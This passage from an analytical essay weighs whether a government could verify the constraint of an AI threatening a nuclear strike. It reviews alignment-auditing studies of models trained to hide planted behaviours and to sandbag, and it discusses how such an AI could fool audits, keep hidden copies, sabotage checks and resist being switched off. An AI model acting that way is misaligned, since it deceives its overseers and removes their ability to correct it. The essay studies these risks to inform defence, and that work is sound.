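*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. One technique from the study exploits the roles in a conversation. A model may keep a secret when it answers as the assistant but reveal it when auditors make it write the user's next message. Auditors can also remove the conversation format and have the model continue plain text.

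People cannot replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with tools succeeded 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, and often fixated on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

Interpretability tools and searches of the model's training data were key to winning. A government would have the training data only if the AI or its developer provided it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since shown that agents using their descriptions of activations can sometimes find the objective without the data, which would make an audit of an uncooperative AI more feasible.

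Shenoy and colleagues trained many models with planted behaviours, then trained a small add-on, called an introspection adapter, that made each of those models describe its own behaviour. With the adapter attached, the replica correctly described 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with two without it. But its descriptions never included the objective behind those behaviours, which was to maximise its reward model's scores, so an auditor relying on them could have missed it.

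### Success rates and false alarms

AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent try to identify each model's planted behaviour. The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone and 58 per cent with the best tool, which used another model to generate many texts for the audited model to continue.

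Success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess it. The average success rate on these models was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An AI with control over its own training could choose whatever method made it hardest to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that the behaviours they planted may be easier to find than ones that arise less directly.

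Shenoy and colleagues reached 59 per cent on the same benchmark using introspection adapters, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool in their comparison. The improvement may be small, since Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58 per cent for their own best tool.

These figures also understate how hard the audit would be for a government. The agent made ten guesses about each model, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. A government would not have the correct answer to check its guesses against. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they did not have.

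Taylor and colleagues measured false alarms in an audit for sandbagging (hiding real abilities) by including models that did not sandbag. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, and the other three had only distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging.

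The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full abilities of the sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too. Taylor and colleagues say their sample was too small to estimate general detection rates.

Introspection adapters did somewhat better on the two sandbagging models. These models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33 per cent of their responses, compared with 15.8 per cent for models with other planted behaviours instead.

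| Audit | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues: human teams | 3 of 4 teams | The game had no innocent models |
| Anthropic: AI agents playing the same game | 13%, or 42% with pooled findings | The game had no innocent models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: 56 models | 35.5% with conversation, 58% with the best tool | Every model had a planted behaviour |
| Shenoy and colleagues: the same 56 models | 59% | Every model had a planted behaviour |
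| Taylor and colleagues: five models, before training | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | 3 of 3 innocent models |
| Shenoy and colleagues: the same two sandbaggers | 33% of responses | 15.8% of responses from other models |

*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives one reason why the success of audits varies so much. The researchers planted biases in clinical models and had an AI agent look for them. The agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily a model talked about its bias. Audits may therefore work best on models that reveal their biases, which a misaligned AI would try not to do.

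### What a passed audit is worth

How much a passed audit should reassure a government depends on how often genuine constraints pass and how often false ones do. Suppose 100 AIs have genuine constraints and 100 have false ones, so the odds are even before the audit. If 95 of the genuine constraints and 30 of the false ones pass, a government that sees a pass can be 76 per cent (95/125) confident that the constraint is genuine. If only five false ones pass, it can be 95 per cent (95/100) confident.

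With the losses used earlier, the government should comply only if q, the chance of a strike after compliance, is below 0.2. Suppose an AI with a false constraint is certain to strike once the government has complied. The weaker audit leaves q at 0.24, so the government should refuse. The stronger audit lowers q to 0.05, so the government should comply.

The first section used a milder assumption, in which an AI without a working constraint is as likely to strike after compliance as after refusal, with p at 0.4. Then q is about 0.10 after the weaker audit and 0.02 after the stronger one, and either would be low enough if nothing else were in doubt. But the audit only tests whether the constraint governs the AI's behaviour. The government also has to know what the constraint says, whether it covers every copy and weapon, and whether it will last. To keep q below 0.2, the government would have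 to be about 87 per cent sure of each of these three things after the weaker audit, or 81 per cent after the stronger one.

A starting confidence of 50 per cent may also be too high for an AI that is threatening a nuclear strike, so the next table compares it with 20 per cent. The last two rows use results from AuditBench and assume that auditors pass every model whose planted behaviour they fail to find. In every row, 95 per cent of genuine constraints pass.

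| Share of false constraints that pass | Confidence after a pass, starting from 50% | Confidence after a pass, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 83% |
| 30% | 76% | 44% |
| 42% (AuditBench's best tool) | 69% | 36% |
| 78% (average on AuditBench's hardest models) | 55% | 23% |

A pass on the hardest models would hardly change the government's mind. The 95 per cent pass rate for genuine constraints is an assumption, and all three innocent models in Taylor and colleagues' game failed their first audit. Less suspicious auditors could pass more genuine constraints, but they would probably pass more false ones too.

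If the results of repeated audits were independent, a second pass on the weaker audit would raise confidence from 76 to 91 per cent. But an AI that can fool one audit can probably fool a similar one, so a second pass may add very little. A government would learn more by combining different methods, such as searching the training data and examining the model's internals.

### Help from the AI itself

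An AI with a genuine constraint would have reason to help its auditors, unlike the models in these experiments, which had learned to conceal something. It could supply its training data, explain how its internals work, or let auditors train copies of it to report on themselves. This could make it much easier to audit than the models in AuditBench.

But a deceptive AI would also offer help, so help is good evidence only if a deceptive AI would struggle to provide it. A formal proof can meet that standard. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust the language model that proposes a proof when a separate checker will reject a wrong one. Most other kinds of help have no such checker. An AI could hand over its training data without the documents that taught it an exception, or give a guide to its internals that is inaccurate only about the parts that matter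 to the audit.

AI can already help people build auditing tools. Over two months, two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to create the tool that came second in the 2026 verification competition. But a tool supplied by a hostile AI could contain a deliberate gap, so the government would have to inspect it or require checkable proofs.

Auditors could test other kinds of help from the AI by planting hidden exceptions in copies of it, without telling it what they were, and checking whether the tools and explanations it provided exposed them. This would catch useless help and some dishonest help, but it would not show that the same methods could find an exception the AI had made itself. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that worked well on models trained in one way often failed on models trained in another, and the auditors would not know how any exception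 the AI had made itself came about.

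## Proving which copies of an AI are bound

An audit examines one model on one set of machines. Even if a government understands an AI's constraint and its auditors are satisfied that the model they tested obeys it, the government still has to establish that this model controls the weapons, that no other copy could order a strike, and that both will stay true.

### Fingerprints of the weights

The simplest tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard procedure calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model's file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Auditors can record the hash of the model they tested and later compare it with that of the model in use. Software companies have relied on hashes for decades, so this part is mature.

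A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but it doesn't show which file is running. Whoever controls the computer could report the audited model's hash while running a different model. If the hash covers only the weights, two agents with the same hash can still behave very differently, because their behaviour also depends on their instructions, memory and tools. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that partly addresses this by tying each output to the hash of the weights, the input and the model's standing instructions.

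### Attestation by hardware

Attestation is evidence from hardware or cryptography about which software a machine is running. Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a machine can prove which software it started with. The checker sends the machine a fresh number. The processor hashes the machine's starting code and settings, combines the hash with that number in a report, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The checker then compares the hash with that of the approved software. The fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The checker has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and its own list of approved software. A government would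 also have to consider whether the AI could have obtained the manufacturer's keys.

Large models run on many chips, which was an obstacle to attestation until recently. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described attestation on Nvidia's AI chips as suited to tasks on a single chip. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems in which attestation covers several chips and encryption protects the links between them. The slowdown is also small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports less than 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

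These environments are most vulnerable to physical attack, because engineers design them to withstand hostile software. The same survey therefore advises assessing the site that houses a machine separately from the report the machine produces. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Nvidia did not claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering. An AI that controlled a data centre through robots or human helpers could be the kind of attacker these designs do not protect against.

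*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated attestation of running models as "near-term", meaning two or three years from wide use. The technology exists, but none of the four large providers Ansari examined offered it to customers of their model services.

### Proofs of computation

A zero-knowledge proof would rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The AI first publishes a value that commits it to a particular model without revealing the weights. With each output, it then supplies a proof that this model produced that output from a given input. This would suit an AI whose weights would reveal how to disable its weapons, because the government could check the proof without seeing the weights. The government would still have to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proofs, and know that the published value belongs to the audited model.

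Researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs to show which model produced an output, but only for small models. For the largest ones, Ansari found that the extra time and computing power needed were still orders of magnitude too great for commercial use, and he estimated that the method was five to ten years away. A nuclear-armed AI might accept these demands, since it would need to prove only a few decisions. But zero-knowledge proofs show only which model produced an output, and attestation shows only which software a machine is running. To make a promise of restraint credible, the AI would also have to show that no computation on another machine would lead to a strike.

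Ansari found none of his twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and there is little reason to expect them to do better against an AI with comparable resources. However, the ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

### A survey written for states

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They assumed that a cheater would have physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on deception, but also that governments wanted an agreement badly enough to let inspectors in.

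Countries would declare their data centres, inspectors would count samples of the chips, and cameras would record anyone moving them. An inspector with enough access can often replace a technical method that is not ready.

Scher and Thiergart wrote that to check how a country uses a model, a verifier has to know about every running copy and confirm that each has the agreed oversight. They thought the most promising way to know about every copy was to keep the weights inside a few guarded data centres, secured even against the operator. A country could also encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could use them, or run one essential layer of the model in a monitored data centre so that no copy would work without it.

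They also suggested that states could agree on rules for how their models should behave, such as "The model will not execute military first-strikes". A verifier would re-run parts of the training to confirm that the declared process produced the model, search the training record for hidden exceptions, and use attestation to confirm that the same model was in use.

The table gives their estimates of how long some of these mechanisms would take to develop, counted from November 2024. The last column is inference, because they were writing about states.

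| Mechanism | Estimated time | What changes if an AI is the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared data centres | Possible at once | The AI may run on machines whose owners don't know it is there |
| Whistleblowers and interviews with staff | Under 1 year | Copies that share a goal have little reason to inform on each other |
| Matching the tested model to the deployed one | 1–4 years | The check covers only the machines the AI presents |
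| Keeping the weights in guarded data centres | 1–5 years | The AI may have copied itself elsewhere before the guarding began |
| Restricting nearly all AI chips to approved models | 2–6 years | The AI's consent is unnecessary, but a few uncovered chips may be enough for it |
| Training models to an agreed specification | "1–100?" years | The AI may have retrained itself since |

The small number of chips needed to run an AI also makes the government's task harder. Much of the survey concerns large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but some of the best models of 2024 could run on about ten. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a secret data centre with 5,000 chips would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and thought that even this would be too little to reveal it. At the same rate, ten chips would use about as much power as 11 homes. Newer models may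 need more chips, but one copy would still be far easier to hide than a training run.

Some of the mechanisms can also work even if they miss most violations. Scher and Thiergart proposed a filter that would flag forbidden requests to a model. They pointed out that it could be fairly unreliable and still work, because a country would have to make many such requests to gain much, and a single detection would expose it. This reasoning may not apply to an order to launch, which may take only one message.

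They also doubted that their mechanisms would withstand a superintelligent AI. The strongest attacks that security planners usually consider involve about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. A similar operation might have 100,000 AI systems working at the level of human experts. Other AI systems could help strengthen the checks, but a misaligned one might sabotage them.

Other surveys have much the same gap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions that states might ban AI from nuclear systems, but leaves the detection of forbidden uses to future work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds little clarity about how to combine mechanisms so that they cover each other's weak points.

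### Which AI made the promise

Even a government that found every copy would have to work out which of them had promised anything. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard this could be with a story set in 2030. A man lets Claude improve his internet connection, and Claude makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the one that approved a suspicious step gave a version number that nobody recognises. It is unclear whether the original Claude and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

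Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity the law needs for AI systems. "Thin" identity connects each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that caused the harm. A misaligned AI acting on its own has no responsible human behind it, so a government would need thick identity to know whose promise it had accepted.

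A fingerprint of an AI's weights does not prove which copies are bound. If the constraint is in the weights, an audit of one copy is some evidence about every exact copy, though a copy with different instructions may face situations the auditors never tested. If the promise exists only in one copy's instructions or memory, the other copies may not have it. A successor with retrained weights has a new fingerprint, so the old audit no longer covers it. The AI may also delegate a task to an agent that runs on another company's model and shares none of its constraints.

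A promise by one instance therefore does not bind another unless something establishes how the two are related. For an exact copy, the evidence could be the shared weights and proof of the instructions it runs under. A successor would need a trustworthy record of how it was made and its own audit. For a delegate, it may be enough to show that it lacks the power to order a strike.

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and sign contracts, but the law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if the action carried a secure digital certificate. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could give other agents limited permissions. The manager would have reason to choose these agents carefully, because one with different goals might take the A-corp's money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues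 expect competition to eliminate A-corps that choose badly, leaving ones that pursue coherent goals.

A similar certificate could make a promise of nuclear restraint easier to verify. If the weapons accepted only orders with an attestation from the audited model, the government would not need to find every other copy, since those copies could not launch anything. But an A-corp's certificate relies on courts and banks to ignore actions without it, while here the launch equipment itself would have to reject orders without the attestation. The government would also have to make sure that the AI could not replace the equipment or lend its certificate to an unbound copy.

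### The chance that one copy escapes

Without such a lock, the government faces a completeness problem, the difficulty of showing that a declaration omits nothing relevant. It can check every copy the AI declares and still miss an undeclared one, just as an inspector can miss an undeclared warhead.

Suppose the AI has five hidden copies and investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance that they find all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that they miss at least one is about 41 per cent. The next table varies the number of copies and the chance of finding each.

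| Chance of finding each copy | One hidden copy | Five hidden copies | Twenty hidden copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% escape | 41% | 88% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

In the earlier example, the government had to be at least 50 per cent sure of the whole constraint before complying. After a search like the first one, it would be only 59 per cent sure that the constraint covered every copy, so it would have to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the other three requirements. This calculation keeps the earlier example's assumptions and also assumes that any free copy can reach a weapon.

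The government would not know how many copies to look for. Suppose it thinks four and five equally likely, and its investigators, who have a 90 per cent chance of finding each copy, find four. The chance of finding exactly four is about 66 per cent if there are four copies (0.9⁴) and about 33 per cent if there are five. The government should therefore still put the chance that a fifth copy is free at one in three.

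Treating the discovery of each copy as independent is a strong assumption. One discovered copy might hold records that lead to the others. But if the AI hid every copy by the same method, and the investigators did not know of it, they might find none. If the investigators always find either all five or none, the chance that at least one copy escapes falls from 41 per cent to 10 per cent, but any escape then involves all five.

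### Agents that refuse forbidden orders

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that generally carry out instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. The treaty might, for example, limit what agents could do to bring about a pre-emptive use of force. If states could verify that their rivals' agents worked this way, they would have evidence of their rivals' future conduct that a diplomatic promise cannot give. The proposal builds on AI companies' existing practice of training models to follow written principles. It is meant to get around two obstacles to agreements on AI, the need for intrusive monitoring and the risk that agents will look for loopholes. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that the plan also faces technical, legal and political hurdles.

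The plan guards against a state that gives a forbidden order. A misaligned AI acting on its own goals would strike without such an order, and training it to obey the treaty would mean overriding those goals. Scher and Thiergart compare giving advanced systems a reliable behaviour specification to the general problem of aligning AI, which is why their estimate for it reaches 100 years.

If no state deployed the AI, there is also nobody to answer for a breach. The article favours attributing an agent's actions to the state that deployed it, so that an injured country can hold that state responsible. It doesn't give the agents legal duties of their own, and it leaves out agents that private parties deploy. A nuclear-armed AI without a state therefore could not simply sign such a treaty in its own name, and a government it betrayed could not seek redress from a sponsoring state.

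One part of the plan could still help. The article considers letting agents interpret treaties under the ordinary international rules, or giving a treaty its own arbitrators. If an outside arbitrator decided whether a government had met the AI's demand, the AI could no longer treat a late delivery as a refusal. The constraint would then have to make the AI obey rulings it disliked.

### Whether the constraint would last

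A hardware attestation report describes the software that a machine started with. To rely on it for years, a government would have to keep requesting new reports and watch for changes to anything the report's hash doesn't cover, such as the agent's memory. Repeated checks could work well for showing that the weights never changed. None of the work described here tests whether a constraint survives when an AI modifies itself, so the rest of the argument is inference from related findings.

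Ansari explains that an AI with frozen weights can still become more capable if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts at a problem, or gets better tools and a lasting memory. It might then encounter situations that auditors never considered when they tested a constraint on a weaker agent, even though the fingerprint still matched.

If the AI could update its weights, every update would produce a new fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure record of changes, which might show that one model came from another with only small alterations. But even a small alteration can matter. Ansari cites research by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, disabled a model's safeguards. The government would therefore need a new audit after each update, and small risks would accumulate. If every update had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the constraint, the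 chance that it survived them all would fall below half after 69 updates, or about 16 months at one update a week.

An AI that valued restraint for its own sake would have reason to pass it on to its successors, but one that accepted restraint only as a limit on its other goals would have reason to build a successor without it. Even an AI that wanted to pass the constraint on might not know how. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to audit the agents they create and sometimes misjudge them, and an AI designing its own successor could misjudge it too.

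Hardware could take some of the decision away from the AI. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and controls what the chip may run, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Such a device might block a new version until the government had approved it. But if the government could also withdraw approval from the current version, it would have an off-switch, and the AI may have made its threat to avoid that. The device could instead let the current version run forever and block only changes to it. The AI would then have to accept losing power relative to any rival that kept improving.

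Even this might not hold for decades. Scher and Thiergart warn that chips would be hard to restrict in a country that had years to build its own, and that a superintelligent AI might find new ways of making advanced chips that escaped existing controls. An AI that was still growing more capable by other means might eventually do the same.

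## Inspecting or surrendering the weapons

A government that cannot be sure an AI's constraint will last could check the weapons instead. People can count, measure and remove warheads without understanding neural networks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can independently confirm, and that nothing comparable exists for AI systems. If inspectors could establish that an AI had no usable nuclear weapon, its code and goals would matter much less, but it also could not credibly threaten to use one.

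### How states check each other's arsenals

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each country could inspect the other's strategic weapons sites up to 18 times a year.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how verification worked under this treaty and two earlier ones. Each country declared where its missiles and bombers were and kept the list up to date. Inspectors visited the declared sites and used simple methods, such as counting missiles and measuring their length. They did not search for secret sites, which each country had to find with satellites and presumably spies. So a successful inspection was good evidence that a declaration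 was accurate, but weak evidence that it was complete.

Missiles and bombers are much easier to count than warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) argues that the old methods are not good enough for monitoring warheads directly, which any treaty to reduce whole stockpiles would require. Satellite images can show that something has moved but not whether it is nuclear.

Inspections continue only as long as both sides allow them. The Covid-19 pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia then refused to restart them and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but neither could send inspectors to check.

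New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. By October the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, reported that no treaty, informal understanding or negotiation had replaced it. A nuclear-armed AI could also stop admitting inspectors, although its refusal would at least warn the government that something had changed.

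The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a different system, called safeguards, to track nuclear material. A state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors check the amounts and look for signs of anything undeclared. The IAEA cannot punish a state that cheats, and its board can only refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

In theory, the IAEA can also demand a "special inspection". But Robert Kelley, who took part in the weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, says in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the agency has in practice forfeited this right by hardly ever using it. Wasil and colleagues note that an opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that the IAEA then inspected and found violations.

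### South Africa's declared history

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, then took them apart before telling anyone. Its president ordered the dismantling in February 1990, and by September 1991 technicians had melted down all the highly enriched uranium from the weapons. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared a large stock of this uranium, but did not have to say what it had been for. On 24 March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying the programme's documents, the president told parliament about the weapons.

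The IAEA's inspectors had to judge whether South Africa's account was complete even though the weapons and most of the papers no longer existed. Their most useful evidence was the uranium. An enrichment plant cannot create uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, so the amount going in should equal the amount in the plant's products and waste. A shortfall could mean that someone had hidden material for another weapon, or just that the measurements were poor.

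The inspectors found apparent discrepancies at both of South Africa's enrichment plants. They gave priority to the one that had made the weapons material and went through thousands of its operating records. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the records explained much of the discrepancy, and the rest was within the normal uncertainty of such data. The inspectors also concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have produced.

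Measurement uncertainty limits what this kind of evidence can show. If an account covers 1,000 kilograms and the measurements are uncertain by 2 per cent, a gap of up to 20 kilograms could result from either measurement error or cheating.

The inspectors also traced the weapons uranium from the plant to the bomb makers and back, and compared identification numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks. But nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, or of how the first device was dismantled. The IAEA reported that it had found "no indication" that any usable sensitive component remained. It did not formally conclude that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for until 2010.

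South Africa was also an unusually easy case. It had invited the inspectors, it granted every request to visit a site, and it had no obvious reason to keep a bomb. An AI that had just used its weapons for coercion would have such a reason. It might also have no human staff for inspectors to interview, and it could forge digital records.

An AI that had seized an existing arsenal might be easier to check than South Africa was in one respect. Inspectors in South Africa had to work out the total number of weapons themselves, whereas the arsenal's owner would know how many warheads were missing. If the owner had lost 40 and recovered 39, it would know to keep looking. But the owner's list would not cover weapons that the AI had taken from another country or built from hidden material.

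Kelley's first lesson from these inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before investigators have studied it. Yet the IAEA's own team recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings and components, which could help someone build a bomb, and then, three months later, the archive records. An AI could agree to delete any weapons designs it held, but would find it very hard to prove that it had kept no copy.

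### Testing a warhead without learning its design

Even if the AI handed over the right number of objects, some might be dummies. If the government that received them had built the weapons itself, it could open them to check. But if the AI had taken one country's weapons to threaten another, the threatened government would want to examine them, while the owner would want to keep their design secret.

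States have the same problem with disarmament. Inspectors need to check that a warhead is genuine, since a country could dismantle a dummy and hide the real one, but the country will not let them see how its warheads work. One solution is an information barrier, a machine that takes the measurements and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argued in an early article, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, that these barriers make inspection equipment more complicated and harder to certify. The inspector has to trust that the machine isn't rigged, and the warhead's owner has to trust that it isn't leaking secrets. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) still calls the authentication of such equipment an open problem.

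*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a test that compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, without measuring the secret. *ZKPs* (2020) likens the method to laying a photograph over its own negative, which leaves a uniform grey.

Suppose a beam passes through the reference warhead and 1,800 particles reach one spot on a detector. Before the test, the owner secretly loads that spot with a count of 3,200. If the tested object matches the reference, another 1,800 particles arrive and the spot reads 5,000. The owner loads every other spot with the count needed to bring its total to 5,000, so a matching object gives 5,000 everywhere. The inspector knew that number beforehand, so the result reveals nothing about the design. If a dummy lets 2,300 particles through to the first spot, that spot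 reads 5,500 and the dummy fails.

The owner could still cheat by preparing a detector to suit the dummy. The owner therefore has to prepare two, and the inspector chooses at random which one to use on the reference and which on the object being tested. A detector prepared for the dummy has an even chance of ending up on the real warhead, where it gives the wrong reading. A cheat would have a (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent, chance of escaping detection over five rounds. In slides on the method, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

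The 2014 proposal relied on simulations, which suggested the test would detect the removal of material from a warhead. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues later built a system and used it to compare test objects, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has demonstrated a different method, which scrambles the measurement with a foil whose composition only the owner knows.

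The secrecy of the MIT method may depend on limiting the number of measurements. In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) worked out the structure of simple layered spheres from about a thousand simulated readings, each a single number. They used idealised objects and assumed that the centre of each was known. Their result does not apply to the Princeton test.

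Both methods need a reference that is a real warhead. If the reference is a dummy, identical dummies will pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) leaves open how to confirm that the reference is real, because the answer would require classified knowledge of where a country's warheads have been. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) notes that researchers still need to study how ordinary differences between objects of the same type affect the results.

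A country that had lost weapons to an AI might be able to supply a genuine weapon from the rest of its stockpile as a reference. If the AI surrendered 40 objects, the test could then show that all 40 were real, but not that the AI had kept no others. The government faces the same problem in ruling out hidden copies of the AI.

### When openness invites an attack

An AI might refuse even a perfect inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that information proving a state is keeping an agreement can also help others attack it. In the paper's model, one state can arm secretly and another must decide whether to trust it. A deal is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating without giving the monitoring state such an advantage that it would rather attack or arm itself.

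Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the first condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the state gains from the deal and would lose if caught. G is how much better off it would be with new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying to get them.

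Suppose λ = 0.2, S = 10 and k = 1. To deter cheating, monitoring has to catch 12.5 per cent of attempts if G is 20, 62.5 per cent if G is 40, and 87.5 per cent if G is 50. One hidden nuclear weapon could be worth a great deal to an AI that had given up the rest, so a government would need very close monitoring.

The second condition becomes harder to meet as monitoring gets closer, especially when the weapons are near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s but still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived there. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials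 took his resistance to mean he was hiding weapons.

In negotiations over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed on much narrower inspections, which included a sensor at one factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

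Coe and Vaynman's archival evidence shows that leaders worried about this trade-off. They also claim, more speculatively, that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. They cite other scholars who think that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had given up its programmes.

Applying the argument to an AI is an inference, but the trade-off could be severe. To check the weapons, inspectors would have to know where they were, and a government that knew this could try to destroy or seize them. Inspectors might also learn where the AI's computers were or how it sent orders. The missile treaty's narrow sensor could hide some of these secrets, but anyone inspecting a weapon would still know where it was.

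With the earlier losses of 100 for a strike and 20 for a concession, suppose the chance of a strike is p = 0.4 if the government refuses and q = 0.3 if it complies. Complying reduces the expected loss from a strike by only 10, which is less than the 20 lost by conceding, so the government should refuse. If inspections cut q to 0.05 and changed nothing else, the reduction would be 35 and the government should comply. But if inspections also gave the government an even chance of disabling the weapons before a strike, p would fall to 0.2 and the reduction to 15, so the government should refuse even though the AI's promise had become credible.

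### Giving up some or all of the weapons

An AI could avoid these difficulties by surrendering everything, since nobody would need to predict what it would do with material it no longer had. There are precedents for moving weapons or their materials out of a country. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the arsenals they had inherited from the Soviet Union, though Kelley notes that there was no systematic international verification. In 1994 the United States secretly flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan.

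But if the AI surrenders all of its weapons before the government decides, p and q both fall to zero. The government can then fully believe the promise, but it has no reason to give anything in return.

The AI would do better to surrender its weapons only after the government complied. As long as the government believed the AI would then surrender them, p would stay at 0.4 and q would be zero, so complying would reduce the expected loss by 40. The difficulty is deciding who goes first, because the AI could keep its weapons after the government conceded, and the government could withhold the concession after the AI disarmed.

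The AI and the humans it is bargaining with could trade weapons for goods in small steps, such as one warhead for each shipment of computing hardware, so that neither side would lose much if the other stopped. This would not work for a guarantee that nobody will switch the AI off, because the AI needs that guarantee to hold long after it has given up its last warhead. Libya disarmed in return for promises about the future and had no way to enforce them in 2011. An AI that knew this history would probably want to keep some weapons.

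Suppose the AI has ten warheads, each accounting for a tenth of the possible loss, and that p is 0.4 and q is 0.1. If the AI gives up three, L falls to 70 and complying still reduces the government's expected loss by 21, just more than the 20 it would lose by conceding. If the AI gives up four, the reduction is 18 and the government should refuse. In practice, the first few warheads probably account for most of the harm, so the AI could give up more and keep its leverage. For the same reason, partial surrender would do little to protect the government. Handing over some warheads would not restrain the AI from using the rest, though it may be weak evidence of good faith.

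### Custody and shared launch authority

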